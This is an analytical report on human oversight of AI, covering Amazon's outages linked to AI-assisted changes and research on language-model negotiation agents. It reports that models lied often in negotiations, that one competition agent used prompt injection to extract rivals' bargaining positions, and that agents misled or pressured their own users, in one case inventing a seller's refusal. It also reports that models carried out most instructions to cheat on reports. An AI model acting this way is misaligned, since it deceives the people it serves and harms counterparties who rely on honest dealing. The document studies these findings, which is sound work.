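Amazon's online shop failed several times in early March 2026. According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents, the company lost about 120,000 orders in a failure on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. The *Financial Times* then reported, citing an email from senior vice president Dave Treadwell, that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

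Amazon denies introducing this rule. It has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its own systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have.

Press accounts of the internal documents give AI a larger role. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of the briefing for Amazon's meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

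NDTV reports a broader 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it and use a tool that enforced Amazon's reliability rules. These requirements reportedly applied whether or not AI had helped with the change. This could explain part of the disagreement, because Amazon could truthfully deny having a special approval rule for engineers who use AI while requiring more approval for all changes to those systems. It does not explain the email about senior sign-off, and the public evidence does not show whether Amazon planned that rule and then dropped it.

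The two rules would affect very different changes. By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI was writing about 90% of the firm's pull requests. A rule for AI-assisted work there would have sent almost everything junior engineers did, including spelling corrections, to a small group of senior engineers. A rule for critical systems would focus the senior engineers' time on changes where a mistake could do the most damage.

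Senior approval might have helped with the outdated wiki, because an experienced engineer could have known that the advice was wrong. According to the competence argument, people are supposed to contribute this kind of context. Senior approval would have been less useful on 5 March, when, according to the internal documents, somebody deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also reports that a requirement for two people to authorise changes was sometimes missing or bypassed. Adding another approver does little if engineers can skip the approval, so Amazon would need software that blocks unapproved releases.

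Amazon had already faced a similar dispute over a December 2025 interruption to one of its cloud services. The *Financial Times* blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, whereas the company blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The Stack reports that Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. "User error" may be accurate, but a company would also use that phrase if the engineer were a moral crumple zone. To judge which applies, an outsider would need to know who decided what the tool could do with an engineer's permissions.

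Amazon said after that incident, and repeated in March, that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data for an independent check. A useful comparison would count incidents per change, because if AI helps with most changes, it will be involved in most incidents even if it doesn't make those changes riskier. The comparison would also account for how critical each system was.

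### Alternatives to reading every change

Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that by June, Amazon's top security engineer was arguing that human approval breaks down when people have to give it repeatedly. The obvious replacement is a second AI, which can read a change within seconds of its submission, so review can grow as fast as the amount of AI-written code.

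The second AI may miss the same faults as the first, though. If one reviewer catches 80% of faults and another catches 80% of those that remain, together they catch 96%, but if the second misses the same faults as the first, the total stays at 80%. Reviews of scientific papers provide some evidence of overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. These results support using AI alongside human reviewers more than replacing people with several AIs, but code may be different because a reviewer can run it.

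A second check is more likely to find what the first one missed if it uses a different method. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out how a program can behave. Amazon says the technique finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. A reviewer or a test normally checks only some of the cases that a rule covers. Automated reasoning can check them all, but someone still has to state the rule correctly.

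Another option is to require human approval only for risky changes. Selective referral in medicine sends doctors the cases where the AI is least certain, but a software company can also sort changes by how much damage a mistake would do. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

Sorting changes can go wrong, because a one-line change may stop an entire shop. Treadwell described updates with a "high blast radius", which spread widely because the systems that distributed them lacked safeguards. A company that gives extra scrutiny only to its checkout and payment programs would overlook this danger. It also needs to protect the systems that release its other software.

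The third alternative is to monitor changes after release, which puts the engineer on the loop instead of in it. Companies can limit the damage from a faulty change by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders an hour, a faulty change blocks every order from customers who receive it, and engineers need half an hour to notice and revert it. The shop would lose 50,000 orders if it released the change to everyone, but 500 if it released it to 1% of customers. Software can also compare error rates between users with and without the change, and revert it without waiting for an engineer.

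### When lighter review is reasonable

Whether a person should review a change depends on how much damage she is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the change contains a fault the tests missed, *c* the share of such faults that the reviewer catches, and *D* the damage if one reaches users. If finding faults is the only purpose of review, it is worth doing when

*p* × *c* × *D* > the cost of the review.

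Suppose *p* is 2%, *c* is 50%, and 24 minutes of an engineer's time cost $40. If a fault would cost $1,000 because someone could quickly revert it, the review prevents $10 of damage on average, which is less than it costs. If a fault in a payment system would cost $500,000, the same review prevents $5,000 of damage on average.

Software can therefore tolerate less thorough human review than insurance claims or court filings. Automated tests reduce *p* before a reviewer sees the change, and the option to revert reduces *D*. Many failures are also obvious. During the March outage at Amazon, more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Rogelberg. By contrast, an insurer may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim, because few patients appeal.

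Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. If an AI writes both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, if an AI writing a program to calculate rent support mistakes back pay for monthly income, it might write a test that expects the wrong figure, and the program would pass. A person who knows the rent support rules would help more by reading that test than by reading the code.

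Some faults also stay hidden long after release. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft shipped in July 2026 for servers that handle traffic to its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use for over three months before the outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff argues that people had built and reviewed the software in the traditional way, so more human review would not necessarily have helped. A trial release to a few users would probably also have missed the bug unless it reproduced the same load.

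Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading changes to it. If they read less of the code, fewer of them will be able to repair it when the AI cannot, much like Bainbridge's plant operators after months of only watching. The loss could be greater where teams of agents write code together and no engineer has followed the work. A company would not see the loss in its revert rate until it had a failure that nobody understood.

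Finally, reverting a program does not undo what it has done. At Amazon, corrupted data took hours to repair after some failures. A company cannot recall customer records it has leaked. An engineer at the housing office could correct the income calculation in five minutes, but that would not restore a home to a family that had already lost it. The family's loss belongs in *D*, but a company that bears only its own costs may leave it out and conclude that human review is unnecessary because reverting is quick and cheap.

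## Language models against business students in negotiation exercises

A company usually cannot take back an offer once a supplier has accepted it, whereas it can revert a faulty software change. Companies are nevertheless automating negotiation, and MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. Many people still regard negotiation as a human skill because a negotiator has to work out what the other side wants while deciding how much of her own position to reveal. This makes it a demanding test of the competence argument. Researchers can also score classroom negotiations exactly because they decide beforehand what every possible deal is worth to each side.

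### Creating value and claiming it

A negotiator's *best alternative* is what she will get if the talks fail, such as another job offer. Textbooks call it a BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Her *surplus* is the value of the deal to her minus the value of that alternative, so a deal with a negative surplus is worse than walking away. The *joint surplus* is the sum of both sides' surpluses. Negotiators create value when they find a deal with a larger joint surplus, and they claim value when they take a larger share of it.

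Suppose a company wants to hire an engineer, and they have to settle her salary and how many days a week she works from home. Each day at home is worth $5,000 a year to her and costs the company $1,000. Her best alternative is an office job that pays $80,000. The company would pay her up to $100,000 if she came in every day, and above that it would rather hire its second choice. In thousands of dollars, the surpluses are

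engineer: salary + 5 × days at home − 80

company: 100 − salary − 1 × days at home.

| Deal | Engineer's surplus | Company's surplus | Joint surplus | Engineer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000, two days at home | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 | 71% |
| $86,000, four days at home | $26,000 | $10,000 | $36,000 | 72% |
| $80,000, four days at home | $20,000 | $16,000 | $36,000 | 56% |

The engineer and the company might start by meeting in the middle, at a salary of $90,000 and two days at home. If she then gives up $4,000 of salary for two more days at home, she is $6,000 better off and the company is $2,000 better off. Cutting her salary by another $6,000 only moves money from her to the company. Percentage shares can also be misleading. The engineer gets 71% of the value in the first deal and 56% in the last, but both deals are worth $20,000 to her.

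To find the better deal, they have to discover that home working matters more to her than to the company. She can help by saying so, but then the company knows it can ask for a lower salary in return. Negotiators therefore have a reason to hide or misstate what they want, which makes good trades harder to find. When price is the only issue, there are no such trades, and any gain for one side comes at the other's expense.

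### GPT-5 against trained students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses to compare language models with people. Each side receives private instructions that state its best alternative to a deal and the value of every possible term. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and software calculates their surpluses from the deal they reach. If they don't reach a deal, each side gets its best alternative.

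The human participants were students at an American business school who had just taken a semester-long negotiation course. Their financial incentives were modest, mainly a $200 lottery prize, but they also received course credit and individual feedback, and had to write an assignment about their own performance. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators.

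In *Main Street*, students tried to sell a small property to GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Price was the only issue, and the joint surplus was always $200,000. In the 68 deals the researchers analysed, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7% (95% confidence interval 35.5% to 44.2%). In half of these deals, GPT-5 had extra software that made it keep private notes on the other side's priorities and plan each round before writing. Its share was 62.4% with the software and 58.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

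Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5's ability to claim value. That may be right, but the students always played the seller, and a role can bring its own advantage. In a similar exercise about a contractor's price, in which models played each other, researchers estimated the effect of the role separately from skill. Their estimates imply that a player in one of the two roles would take roughly 60% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent, which is about what GPT-5 took from the students. The buyer in *Main Street* may have had no such advantage, or even a disadvantage. Testing this would have required some students to play the buyer, or pairs of students to negotiate with each other in the same exercise.

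In *Hire Talent*, a recruiter and a candidate had to settle seven terms of a job offer, such as salary, start date and location. This time the researchers assigned the roles at random. In the 40 deals analysed, students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). The confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the true result could be a modest advantage for GPT-5 or a clear advantage for the students. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference".

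The students did better in *Hire Talent* than in *Main Street*, but they had received coaching on trading concessions immediately before *Hire Talent* and did it as a take-home assignment instead of in class. Either change could explain the improvement, so it does not establish that people can keep up with language models in more complicated negotiations.

### Finding the better deal

The researchers used another job-offer exercise, *SnyderMed*, to measure how well negotiators create value. Students negotiated with other students, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus on average. GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%. With the note-taking and planning software, five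 models beat the students and none did significantly worse.

These averages count only valid agreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the extra software averaged 86.0%, but it reached a valid agreement in only 12 of 20 attempts. Counting the other eight as zero lowers its average to about 52%. GPT-5 without the software failed once in 20 attempts, and counting that failure as zero lowers its average to about 91%, still slightly above the students' average for completed deals. Two copies of one model may also interpret each other's messages unusually well, so GPT-5 might create less value with a human counterpart.

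Some models made more basic mistakes. To select models for the study, the researchers ran an exercise in which no deal was possible, because the buyer of a site needed complete freedom to change its use and the seller would not allow any change at any price. Of the 232 models that worked reliably, 83 agreed to a sale at least once in six attempts. Some models that passed this test often miscalculated their own results. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its final deal in only 5.4% of multi-issue negotiations, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 was right every time. A company could catch both kinds of mistake without an experienced negotiator, by using ordinary software to check proposed deals against fixed limits.

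### Lying and its rewards

Zhu and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it was presented as fact and contradicted or went beyond the negotiator's private instructions. Saying the budget is tight does not count, but inventing a spending limit imposed by a boss does. In negotiations between models without the extra software, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 told 34, GPT-5 told 23 and Grok 4 told 11. These rates come only from negotiations between models, so they do not show whether models lie more than students do.

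Many models lied more when price was the only issue. The rate for o4-mini rose from 6 lies per 100 messages in multi-issue negotiations to 47 in price negotiations, perhaps because an opponent cannot check claims about costs or rival quotes. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 48 to 24.

GPT-5 counted the lies. On a sample of 96 transcripts, its counts agreed fairly well with those of two human readers (a correlation of 0.76), who agreed slightly less well with each other (0.64). When eight different models judged the full set, they agreed only weakly with each other. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but several leading models almost certainly lied often.

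Negotiators who lied more did slightly better. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, a negotiator who told one more lie per message than her opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. At that rate, one extra lie in every four messages would correspond to about 0.8 points. This is a correlation, and a generally aggressive approach could explain both the lies and the larger share. Lying was also not necessary for success, since Grok 4 rarely lied and still did about as well as many models that lied more.

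Negotiators in the exercises also risked little by lying, because each exercise was a single encounter. In business, a supplier who discovers an invented rival quote may refuse to deal with the company again. A second AI judge rated how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business, and those who took more of the surplus tended to get lower ratings. Human approval of the final contract would do little to prevent lying, because the manager who signs it sees the price but not the false claim that helped to obtain it. A person or other software would have to read the messages. Whether to bluff at all is also the company's decision, but an agent may make it without anyone there having considered the question.

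### Knowing what the other side wants

GPT-5's results suggest that models negotiate at least as well as trained students, but researchers at the software company Salesforce reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. The scores below are averages for completed deals, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal.

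| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the seller did worse and the buyer did better, even though the seller should have been able to charge for it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early, but then conceded those points without asking for enough in return. For example, when sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when buyers gave up theirs. In the job example, the company would learn how much the engineer values home working and grant her four days of it without changing the salary.

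The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers tried to fix this by requiring each agent, before every offer, to state what it would give and what it wanted in return. Among informed agents, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested newer models with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 models held 1,800 negotiations, each over a single price, against a simulated counterpart. Because the researchers knew the counterpart's hidden price limit, urgency and attitude, they could calculate the best possible strategy against it. When a deal was possible, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini reached one at least 95% of the time, but the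 share of the available surplus they took varied greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4%. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro took only 52.2% despite closing 99.9% of possible deals, so a company that judged its agent by the number of deals closed would have picked the wrong one.

All 13 models did worse when the counterpart's messages contained honest clues to its attitude. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led models to concede too much. This is a weakness, although most models' scores fell by only a few percentage points.

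Better information helped some models only if it was exact. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics closed just 1% of the gap between its results and the best possible ones, while telling it the actual characteristics closed the gap completely. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even when told the actual characteristics. The Salesforce finding may therefore not apply to stronger models, although exploiting a known price limit is easier than building a series of trades from a ranked list of ten priorities, and neither study tested a model like Opus 4.7 on the harder task.

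### Why the verdicts differ

PieArena and TERMS-Bench disagree partly because they use different standards of comparison. GPT-5 beat its student opponents in *Main Street* by taking 60.3% of the surplus. GPT-5.5 took a similar share, 60.6%, in TERMS-Bench, but this counts as a shortfall because it was only about two-thirds of what the best possible strategy would have earned. No student has played against TERMS-Bench's simulated counterpart, and a person would probably fall well short of the best strategy too. The two results are compatible because an AI can beat trained people and still earn much less than it could have.

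The Salesforce study tested the narrower question of whether an agent gains from knowing more. It included no people, so it cannot show that people would have used the information better. It also relied on Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, and Zhu and colleagues tested neither model. In PieArena, the choice of model alone decided whether the AI did better or worse than the students at creating value.

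*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine freely available language models with software built specifically for negotiation in a simulated freight market. The language models lost to the two strongest negotiation programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Practical details of the test may have affected this result. The models were fairly small, and one of the largest almost never completed a deal because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' single graphics processor. Specialised software may still be the better choice for a narrow task such as haggling over freight prices, but the study provides little evidence about the strongest commercial models.

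Negotiators can also reach similar results through different behaviour. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which groups of people and groups of models achieved a similar total surplus. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, whereas people held out for more and were rejected more often. A company that values speed might prefer the models' approach, while one with a strong bargaining position might prefer to hold out for more.

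### How instructions change the outcome

A person can influence a negotiation by writing the AI agent's instructions, without approving any offer. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote such instructions, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so the systematic differences between them came from the instructions.

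Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals but took less from each. Dominant agents took more from the multi-issue deals they reached, but the joint surplus was smaller. The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly, much as negotiation teachers have advised people to do for decades. Before negotiating, it worked out its priorities, its limits, the other side's likely interests and several possible strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 1% for creating value and the top 7% for claiming it.

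The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, a technique that would not work on a person. It put commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, then pushed for terms close to that position. Its opponents rated their experience among the worst 4% in the competition. A company whose agent was manipulated this way would get a bad deal because of a security flaw, and a manager who saw only the final price might blame a tough supplier.

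GPT-4o-mini was also by far the weakest model in TERMS-Bench, so stronger models may respond differently to the same instructions. But instructions had a large effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) too. In its simulated supply chains, models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint surplus, before counting the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay cost 21% to 34% of the surplus. The level of patience set in an agent's instructions affected the division of the surplus more than any other factor. A manager might therefore do more good by choosing that level carefully than by checking the final price.

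### What the exercises leave out

In all these exercises, the researchers fixed the payoffs in advance. The engineer's instructions would state that a day at home is worth $5,000, and her task would be to get the best total. An organisation often has no such figure. If the housing office negotiated with a landlord, somebody would have to decide how much extra rent to pay for a building with a lift. The lift would help disabled tenants, but the extra rent would leave less money for other families. A high score shows that a model can pursue a goal it has been given, but it isn't evidence for or against the authority argument, which is about who may set the goal.

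PieArena and the Salesforce study also cover only two-party negotiations. With three or more parties, some can make a deal that excludes the others, and each party's best alternative depends on what the rest agree among themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have tested language models in games with several parties, but Zhu and colleagues leave such negotiations to future work, so PieArena does not show how models would compare with trained students in them.

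Nobody outside the exercise had to accept the result, either. A union negotiator may get a pay deal that is excellent by any formula and then lose the members' vote because they feel she ignored the night shift. She has to learn what members will tolerate, even if it changes during the talks, and then persuade them to accept the deal, and people often fail at this too.

These gaps are not evidence that AI would do badly. The studies did show some limits: two models gave away the advantage of knowing the other side's priorities, 13 models did worse when they received honest clues, and several models lied often. These findings apply only to the versions tested, and organisations now use newer models. None of the exercises tested how well models or students negotiate for a divided group. Zhu and colleagues compared people alone with AI alone. They did not test a student supervising GPT-5, so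 their results don't show whether a reviewer would have improved its deals. Experiments in which AI agents bargain on people's behalf come closer to answering that question.

Researchers could test the missing condition with a fairly small change to PieArena. A group of people with conflicting wishes would agree on instructions, a student or a model would negotiate for them, and the group would then vote on the deal without knowing who had negotiated it. If groups rejected the models' deals more often, that would be good evidence that human negotiators contribute something the current scores don't measure. If groups accepted the students' and models' deals equally often, the case for a human negotiator would have to rest on authority or accountability instead of skill.

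## AI agents that bargained on people's behalf

The students in the negotiation exercises knew what every term was worth because the researchers had told them. An agent that bargains for a real person first has to find out what she wants, which she may not have thought through. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which employees let the company's AI model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for a week without asking them to approve any of the deals.

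### A market without approval

Sixty-nine people from Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered, and each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. The volunteers did not write detailed instructions. One asked for and received an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. They could not ask the people they represented any further questions.

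Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. On average, participants rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

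Volunteers from an AI company are probably more willing than most people to let an AI spend their money. They were also trading with colleagues, so their agents faced little of the pressure or trickery they might meet in an open market. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

### Stronger and weaker agents

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Among items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median item cost only $12. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two markets, for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

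Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change how often it sold items or, after Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices, how much it sold them for. By contrast, instructions had large effects in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Those competitors wrote their agents' instructions themselves and were trying to win, so their instructions probably varied more than those based on a short interview.

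Most people with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed. Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. But with so few people, the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be from about 42% to 76%, so quite a few may have noticed a difference.

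Asking people to approve each deal would probably not have protected them. The owner of the broken bike would have had little reason to refuse $38, because she could not know that a better agent would have got $65. Finding that out requires comparing prices over many deals or having a second agent negotiate the same sale, as Anthropic did. A manager who approves one contract at a time could not make these comparisons, but a company that uses negotiating agents could make them regularly.

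### The second snowboard

One participant found at the exchange that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately after such a short interview, but the purchase left him with two identical snowboards.

He could have prevented this in seconds if the agent had asked him, because he knew what he owned and the agent did not. Checking would have been quick for the other participants too. Each of the 186 deals involved two people, so participants would have had to make 372 decisions, or between five and six each. At a minute per decision, this would probably have taken most of them less time than the interview.

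The snowboard and the bike call for different checks. A person can usually tell at once whether she wants an item, but she may not know whether an agent got the best price for it. Her approval is therefore most useful when the agent lacks a fact that she has, and much less useful when the agent negotiates poorly.

Approving the final deal would not have revealed what an agent made up along the way, as with the lies in the negotiation exercises. During a long discussion about a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent falsely said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving house. The day out went ahead, and the false excuse did no harm.

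### People who altered good proposals

A person who reviews every move can catch mistakes like the snowboard, but an online experiment suggests that this much review can make the results worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. The researchers scored each group by its total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

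Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The *coach* commented on a move the player had already planned. The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also choose not to use the AI on any turn. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those from an earlier study, in which groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the possible gain.

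| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group's gain (percentage points) | Average value of accepted trades proposed with AI | Average value of accepted trades proposed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 | 3.29 | 3.11 |

People liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but only the delegate significantly raised the group's gain (*p* = 0.033). That result was not significant after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10).

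Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Among players who asked the adviser for a proposal, 29% changed it before sending it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players changed their offers after the coach's comments, and players kept to their first decision 96% of the time when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer. The AI's proposals tended to produce more value than people's own, so each change or refusal risked losing some of that value.

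This is the strongest evidence in these experiments against routine human approval, because the AI was the same in all three games and only the person's control over it differed. But the filter may not explain most of the effect. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help were worth nearly as much as the delegate's, and there were about as many of them (158 and 160). Nearly 90% of the gap between adviser and delegate games came from trades that people proposed without AI, based on multiplying the number of trades by their average value. The delegate's bolder offers may have improved the trading for everyone. Or better players may have chosen to play by hand when the only alternative was to give up control, a possibility that Zhu and colleagues also raise.

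The game also favoured the delegate in some ways. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to answer, which left less time to read and consider advice. The researchers also did not tell players how good the AI was. If people knew an agent's record, they might alter fewer good proposals, but they might also miss more bad ones. The doctors who classified heart sounds, for example, believed that their AI was 96% accurate and trusted it too much.

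Finally, the game rewarded only the gain from a single session with strangers. Players often preferred small, even swaps, which lose value in the game but might build trust between departments that must negotiate again next year. Players also did not know which offers came from an AI, though this uncertainty may do little harm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, payoffs were similar whether people knew they were dealing with a human or could not tell if a language model was making the decisions. People who know they face an AI may be more guarded.

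### What changes when the user takes part

*Choose Your Agent* measured how people change an AI's proposals, but the AI may also behave differently when a person is involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. In some negotiations, each agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, one agent could consult its user before and during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another AI model simulated the users, so the study is only indirect evidence about people.

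Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. About half of this gain remained if the user gave real answers only at the start, and all of it disappeared if the user replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". The biggest gains came in selling a single item and splitting $100, two games where one side's gain was the other's loss. Having a user made no significant difference in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides could gain from a good trade. This fits the results of *Choose Your Agent*, which measured the whole group's gain. A user's involvement may help her side claim a larger share without increasing the total gain.

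Agents with a user also behaved worse. By an AI judge's count, the share that misled or improperly pressured the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%, and in 14.3% of negotiations an agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rates ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

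None of this misconduct was associated with better deals. Even when users sent only neutral messages, agents misled or pressured them in 8.6% of negotiations. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

The main problem for human approval is that users had to consent to the final deal but could not see the messages between the agents. If a user accepts a price because her agent invented a refusal by the seller, she has formally exercised her authority, but on false information. Organisations could reduce this risk fairly easily by having separate software show users the actual offers instead of relying on the agent's summary.

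### Dishonest results that nobody asked for

People can also use an agent to get a dishonest result without asking for one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. When people reported ten rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report after each possible roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. The share fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

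The dial let people profit from false reports without explicitly asking for them. Someone who turned it towards profit could tell herself, or an investigator, that she had never told the machine to lie. This weakens the answerability argument when a manager gives an agent only a goal, because the manager can later blame the agent for how it pursued that goal.

In the die-roll task, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a second task, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they intended machines to declare slightly less than human agents. The larger difference was that language models obeyed more often. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and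 60% in the tax task. A company that replaces an employee who would refuse such instructions with an obedient agent loses a check on dishonest managers.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These are now old, so current models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective. Requiring people to approve each false report might also restore some of the reluctance they felt when reporting for themselves. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help if people approved the reports without reading them.

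### Limits set beforehand

A person can keep her authority over an agent without approving its every move if she gives it a *mandate*, which states in advance what it should try to achieve and what it may not do. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, recommends a hard spending limit. An alert is a poor substitute because it arrives after the agent has spent the money.

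Agents seem to follow clear numerical limits well. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave 16 models shopping tasks and changed one detail at a time. When the price was 20% above the user's stated limit, the models almost never bought the item. Below the limit, many bought too readily, for example when a shopper was worried about whether shoes would fit and the product information on fit was missing or contradictory. Under the most cautious instructions, the models always held back in such cases, but under the most permissive ones they held back only about 60% of the time. In 60% of the purchases they made on such weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

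A single mandate will not suit everyone, either. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to imagine themselves as the shopper and decide whether the agent should buy, ask first or leave the item alone. Even when every detail was favourable, most answers were against buying without asking. A statistical model based on a person's own earlier answers predicted the rest with 55% to 93% accuracy, compared with 30% to 68% for one based on other people's answers. For the one participant they tested, answers about clothes predicted answers about hotels poorly. A short interview covering everything at once, like those in Project Deal, is therefore unlikely to capture where someone wants their agent to stop.

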